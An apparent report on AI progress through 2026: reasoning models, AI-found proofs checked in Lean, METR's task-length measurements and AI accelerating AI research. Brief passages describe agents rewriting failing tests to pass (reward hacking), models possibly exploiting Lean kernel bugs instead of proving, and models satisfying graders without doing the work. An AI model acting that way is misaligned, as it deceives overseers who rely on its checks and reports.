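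The first version, R1-Zero, raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches without being shown how. But the reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so Guo and colleagues built R1 in several stages, starting with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Only the last stage used rewards based on people's preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, that broader stage was feasible only once the earlier ones had made the model's reasoning solid.

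### Longer working at answer time

OpenAI had released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, four months before R1. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the same AIME problems and o1 solved 74 percent. OpenAI attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning, which had taught o1 to use its intermediate steps productively. It also found that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computing on each answer.

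Writing out more steps helps a model because a Transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token. A model that answers at once has to find the whole solution in a few passes through the network. If it writes 10,000 tokens first, it gets 10,000 passes, and later passes can use earlier results. To multiply 47 by 38, for example, it can write down 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 8 = 376, then add them to get 1,786.

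A developer can also run the model many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer should appear about 26 times and any wrong one about six times at most, so the vote will nearly always be correct. Voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74 to 83 percent, using 64 times the computation. Voting works for numerical answers because they can match exactly, but it wouldn't work for a marketing plan because all 64 drafts would be different.

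### From contests to research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder than the AIME. Over two days, contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Silver |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, and an experimental OpenAI model | 35 each | Gold |
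| 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each | Gold |

The test conditions also became closer to those for human contestants. In 2024 experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later both models worked from the ordinary text and met the contestants' time limit. AFP (2026) reported the two perfect scores in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them, according to NDTV.

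Contest problems have short solutions that the organisers already know, whereas in research nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists or how long it will be. Early AI results in research mathematics were modest. In 2025 a team that included the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano tested AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better solutions by revising programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and equalled it for 36. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results within months.

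Progress was much faster in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first AI solution of a somewhat famous problem to May, when OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down even when the force pushing the fluid is smooth. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems to be solved. In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once.

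### How Lean checks a proof

Few people could read that many papers carefully, so mathematicians rely more and more on Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant. A proof in Lean has to account for every step, including those that an ordinary proof leaves for an expert reader to fill in.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, a user first defines an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The user then takes two such numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, and gives *m* + *n* as the *k* for their sum. Lean can confirm that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*) with a rule of arithmetic from its library. Each step must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem under fixed rules of logic. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether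 a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it.

Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Translating a long proof used to be very slow. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 an Anthropic model produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The model was translating a known argument, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, and the proof's 13 million lines were probably far more than necessary. Pruning cut another AI translation from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

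Lean can confirm only the statement that somebody typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Lean's kernel may also contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that a model might exploit one when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen a model try this without being told to. The main defence is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

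Lean is useful for training models as well as for establishing trust in proofs. Most research problems ask for a proof, which a program can't grade by comparing it with a number. If the proof is written in Lean, the kernel can accept or reject it automatically. This provides the clear score that reinforcement learning needs, and AlphaProof was trained this way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 7 and 13 occur irregularly, but mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that this estimate is always very good. Below a trillion, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes. If the hypothesis is true, the error is no more than about 1.1 million; the actual error is about 38,000. The hypothesis was originally stated in terms of the zeta function, and says that all the function's zeros,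 apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how far the estimate is from the actual number of primes.

AI made its first serious progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts a weaker limit on the error in estimates of the number of primes. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

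On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted the proof. One checker took about 28 minutes to verify the whole proof, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

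Alpöge contributed much of the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he writes that he had set the pair to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and had found the right setting in which to try them. The argument also derives partly from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed Alpöge, including an unexpectedly long chain of constructions at the centre of the proof. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he also had reason to claim the credit himself, so his account is fairly good evidence that the model did more than carry out instructions.

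Specialists had expected the problem to remain unsolved for much longer. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and forecasters surveyed that autumn gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably has almost no economic effect for now. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, doubts that it will change many lives, since mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had proved hundreds of theorems that assumed it. People also have to work out what the proof means. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out. Checking it took a day, but Williams expects mathematicians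 to spend months studying it for new ideas. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty of explaining them may limit progress in mathematics.

### Algebra, physics and optimisation

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have longer formulas, but the two still differ only in their signs. Even so, the permanent seems to be far harder to calculate. For a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, a standard method finds the determinant in about a million steps, while the best known methods for the permanent need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

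Leslie Valiant conjectured that no clever sequence of additions and multiplications could make the permanent easy. The two companies' models proved him right. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound for an *n*-by-*n* table as

steps ≥ *e*^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. A polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals *e*^(5 log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*. The permanent therefore needs more than polynomially many steps, though the proof leaves open whether it needs as many as 2ⁿ. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker.

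People posed the VP≠VNP problem and built the surrounding theory, but they are credited with little else in the published work. Anthropic's 70-page paper has no human author, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI's proof appeared less than four hours later and differs from Anthropic's at some key points. Because two laboratories solved the same 47-year-old problem, it is hard to attribute the result to one lucky run.

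Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use it with great success, often by calculating on a grid of points, but nobody had proved that a consistent theory remains when the grid spacing shrinks to zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure theory, without other kinds of matter, is well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is the mass gap, the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

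Linear programming has the most obvious commercial use of the four. A bakery that wants the most profitable mix of bread and cakes, given its flour and oven time, has a linear programming problem, and airlines and refineries solve much larger ones every day. Previous methods with a guaranteed reasonable running time needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-designed method whose number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are, as Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

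OpenAI released a second result in optimisation alongside it. The possible plans in a linear programming problem form a many-sided solid, and the widely used simplex method searches for the best plan by moving along the solid's edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture stated that a reasonably short path always exists between any two corners. OpenAI's AI disproved it, so on some solids the simplex method must take a very long path even if it chooses edges perfectly. People had posed both questions, and in 2010 Francisco Santos had disproved a stricter version of the Hirsch conjecture. Neither result will necessarily save businesses money, because existing software already solves most practical problems quickly, and a better guarantee for the worst case may not make a method faster on ordinary problems.

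### What AI has not solved

As of early December 2026, AI had not settled whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). A solution to a large sudoku is easy to check and seems hard to find, but nobody has proved that no fast method exists. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of this question. Varun Kanade of Oxford, whom 张 cites, thinks P versus NP will need new methods. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Fortnow (2026), another complexity theorist, predicts in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he won't live to see one. The mass gap problem, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture also remain open.

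Elliptic curves show a more specific limit, because AI made a human idea much more productive there but didn't replace it with a better one. These curves are given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Drawing the tangent to the curve at that point leads to another, *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, and repeating such constructions produces infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest in this way, apart from a finite set of special ones. This curve has rank 1, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November 2026 report in Quanta Magazine, describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months, using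 a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

### Does this training add abilities?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models lacked general problem-solving ability. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, they wrote out less reasoning even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct method didn't help.

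Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that very long lists of moves ran into limits on the length of an answer. Models did well when he asked them instead for a program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said that he had begun the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. A more careful follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), found that models could solve solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which needs only 255 moves, so the length limit can't be the whole explanation.

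Small mistakes also add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time will complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi on only about 36 percent of attempts. Apple had found a real weakness in 2025 models working without tools, but the result has proved a poor guide to harder problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than any list of moves in those puzzles, and it became possible partly because Lean can identify a faulty step so that the model can try again.

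A more lasting question is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or makes it use what it already has more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. For example, a model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Training that raises the 2 percent to 60 looks like a new ability, even though the original model could already solve the problem occasionally.

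The scoring formula shows why this might happen. If a model never solves a problem, every attempt in the group scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. But a model can learn from easier problems and then solve harder ones. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the two findings. In its experiments with artificial problems, reinforcement learning added ability when pretraining had supplied the basic skills and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

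The distinction may not matter much to customers, because a system that succeeds 60 percent of the time is useful in ways that one that succeeds 2 percent of the time is not. It matters more for forecasts. If Liu and colleagues are right, further practice can keep extending what models can do, but the models will still need broad pretraining first. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, since no training text contained them, but they don't show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

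### Work without a clear answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of knowledge than olympiads. Experts in more than 100 subjects wrote its questions, and the best model scored 8 percent on the full set in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Some of the original answers were doubtful, particularly in chemistry and biology, and the organisers have since made a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on that set in independent testing, so errors in the questions can't explain the rise. The gains reach beyond mathematics, but about two fifths of the questions are mathematical, and the exam includes only questions whose answers are easy to mark.

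Early evidence on tasks without a fixed answer was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred o1's preview version to GPT-4o for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for personal writing. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. When the researchers trained the same model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved it in other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. The reinforcement learning result is some of the best evidence that practice on checkable problems builds habits that are useful more widely, but the gains in other subjects were far smaller than the gain in mathematics.

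Developers can also try to turn unclear tasks into checkable ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) gave a grading model a checklist for each medical question, with items such as whether the answer mentions a dangerous side effect. Training on these scores worked better than training on a single overall rating. But a checklist covers only what its writer thought of, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the job well. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, and training against that judge would have rewarded many freelance projects that people rejected.

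Williams suggests that AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for this, since the best model still failed most of the index's projects in the month of the Riemann proof. But the top score had risen steeply within about a year, which would be surprising if progress were limited to problems with answers that can be checked.

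When graders are unreliable, a developer can pay experts to mark the work instead. If an expert earning $50 an hour takes ten minutes to mark each attempt, marking 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks costs about $1.3 million. The leading companies can easily afford that for legal briefs or building plans. Expert marking doesn't help with a hiring decision or a new product, where even the best expert may have to wait a year or more to learn whether the choice was right.

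## Software agents and the automation of AI research

A coding agent is a language model that writes and changes software through a series of actions, such as opening files and running programs. In early 2025 the best agents succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 they succeeded as often on tasks that take more than three working days. AI is software, so agents that can do AI researchers' work might speed up progress towards automating other jobs.

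### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold runs it and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and the process repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

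Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its website charges for delivery on orders of exactly $50. An agent might fix this as follows:

1. It searches the shop's code for the word "delivery" and reads the files it finds.
2. It notices that one line gives free delivery only above $50, and plans a change.
3. It edits the line and adds a test for an order of exactly $50.
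4. It runs all the shop's tests. The new one passes, but an old one fails because the refund code has its own copy of the delivery rule.
5. It reads the error message, corrects the refund code and runs the tests again.

The last step lets an agent recover from mistakes that would spoil a single answer. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of being right and the tests catch every fault, three attempts give an 87.5 percent chance of a working program. But real tests miss some faults, and an agent may not know that the shop plans to change its delivery prices next month. An agent can also make a failing test pass by rewriting the test, which developers call reward hacking.

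### How METR measures the length of tasks

The AI evaluator METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
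2. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. People check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 0.86, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

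A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

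METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025. The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier rate. The increase from one hour to 27 took 20 months, which is equivalent to a doubling every 4.2 months, though the tasks also changed during that time.

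If the latest pace continued, the time horizon would reach about 170 hours, or one working month, in autumn 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. The human completion times also come from people who were new to the code, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

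The 50 percent standard is low for most businesses. In the example above, the model with a two-hour time horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 34 seconds or less, if the curve still held for such short tasks. METR does not publish a 99 percent time horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It does publish 80 percent time horizons, which have followed a similar trend to the 50 percent ones.

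Very long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In METR's January 2026 version of the test, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, and the November update added longer tasks. But the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, so a 27-hour time horizon on the new set is not strictly comparable with a one-hour horizon on the old set. The roughly 230 tasks in the older set also came from only about 80 families of related tasks, according to METR (2026), so they provided less independent evidence than 230 unrelated tasks would have.

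The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour result could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The growth rate could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

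The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, when the time horizon was already past 30 minutes.

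Agents remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks without a clear score, but these tasks include an AI researcher's most valuable decisions, such as which problem to study next.

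Data from inside AI companies suggest a much shorter time horizon on everyday work than METR's tests do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete real research tasks. The comparison implies that at 80 percent reliability the time horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation from METR's tests gave 26.7 hours.

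The extrapolation accounts for part of this gap. METR's own result of 27 hours is for 50 percent reliability. If the 80 percent time horizon is about a fifth as long, as in the earlier example, it is a little over five hours, which is still about 27 times the OpenAI figure. Some of the companies' real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, his comparison is a strong reason not to treat METR's time horizon as the length of job a company can hand to an agent.

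### METR's trials with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR also tested how AI affects people's work on real software. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They listed 246 fixes and improvements they needed to make, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. On average, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The trial is good evidence about these developers and tools, but 16 people are too few to represent the whole profession.

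METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both margins of error included zero effect. METR also considered the estimates unreliable, because many developers would no longer do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the trial. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

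The slowdown in the first trial is compatible with the time horizon of about an hour that METR measured in the same period. For the time horizon, METR compared agents working alone on clean tasks with people new to the code. The developers in the trial had worked on their own programs for an average of five years and knew many unwritten rules about what counted as good code for them. They also had to write requests, wait for answers and correct the results.

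The same AI can slow down a developer who knows a program well and speed up a newcomer. Suppose asking for a piece of code and checking it takes 25 minutes, the AI's version is usable a quarter of the time, and otherwise the developer has to do the whole task. A developer who needs 60 minutes without AI will take 25 + 0.75 × 60 = 70 minutes on average, or 17 percent longer. A newcomer who needs three hours without AI will take 25 + 0.75 × 180 = 160 minutes on average, or 11 percent less.

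The result for the expert soon changes as agents become more reliable. The average falls to 55 minutes at a success rate of 50 percent, and to 31 minutes at 90 percent. We therefore can't infer much from the 2025 trial about how fast developers work with the agents of late 2026. The trial is still an important reason to be cautious about self-reports, because the developers misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points.

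### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies use AI to do much of their own programming. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

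More code does not mean proportionally more research. In a discussion that METR researcher Thomas Kwa started about Anthropic's figures, one commenter noted that faster coding may let a team test more ideas without making good ideas more common. If researchers spend half their time on necessary work other than coding, even instant coding can at most double their output.

Staff surveys are also weak evidence. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

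A more direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

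The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

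AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than what METR measured. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress on less clearly defined work may not have sped up as much.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up, it alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

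Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. METR's access and its freedom to disclose that redactions were made make its conclusion more credible than a company's own statement, but still much weaker evidence than published data would be.

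Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version of that report, it called a factor above two plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

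According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, the company can meet the threshold before any doubling has happened, so meeting it would not be enough to confirm METR's estimate.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of the progress in AI comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not sped up much. If compute and better methods normally contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Researchers also need compute to test those methods. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour when compute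 stays the same, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra suggests that researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, after allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find. She notes that Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar gain, of twelvefold. Their reports do not strongly support her estimate, because the developers METR studied badly misjudged their own speed. Her calculation also depends on several uncertain assumptions.

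Forecasters have nevertheless taken METR's estimate seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members of the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the member with the shortest timeline had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

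### When progress speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, producing an "intelligence explosion". According to growth economics, each improvement makes the next one come sooner only if the increase in research output more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

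Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the condition from a standard formula for the growth of technology. With *A* for the efficiency of AI software and *L* for the amount of research labour, the growth rate of *A* is

growth rate = *δ* *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The constant *δ* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

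If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips *C*, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate = *δ* *C*^*λ* *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 2^−0.6, or 0.66. Together they raise the growth rate by 15 percent. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if *λ* is 0.8 and the first doubling takes six months.

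| Value of *β* | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | Accelerates |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 21 months | Slows down |

In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into less than four years. The formula then gives an infinite value at a finite time, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. A singularity in a model means that progress becomes extremely fast until something the model leaves out stops it.

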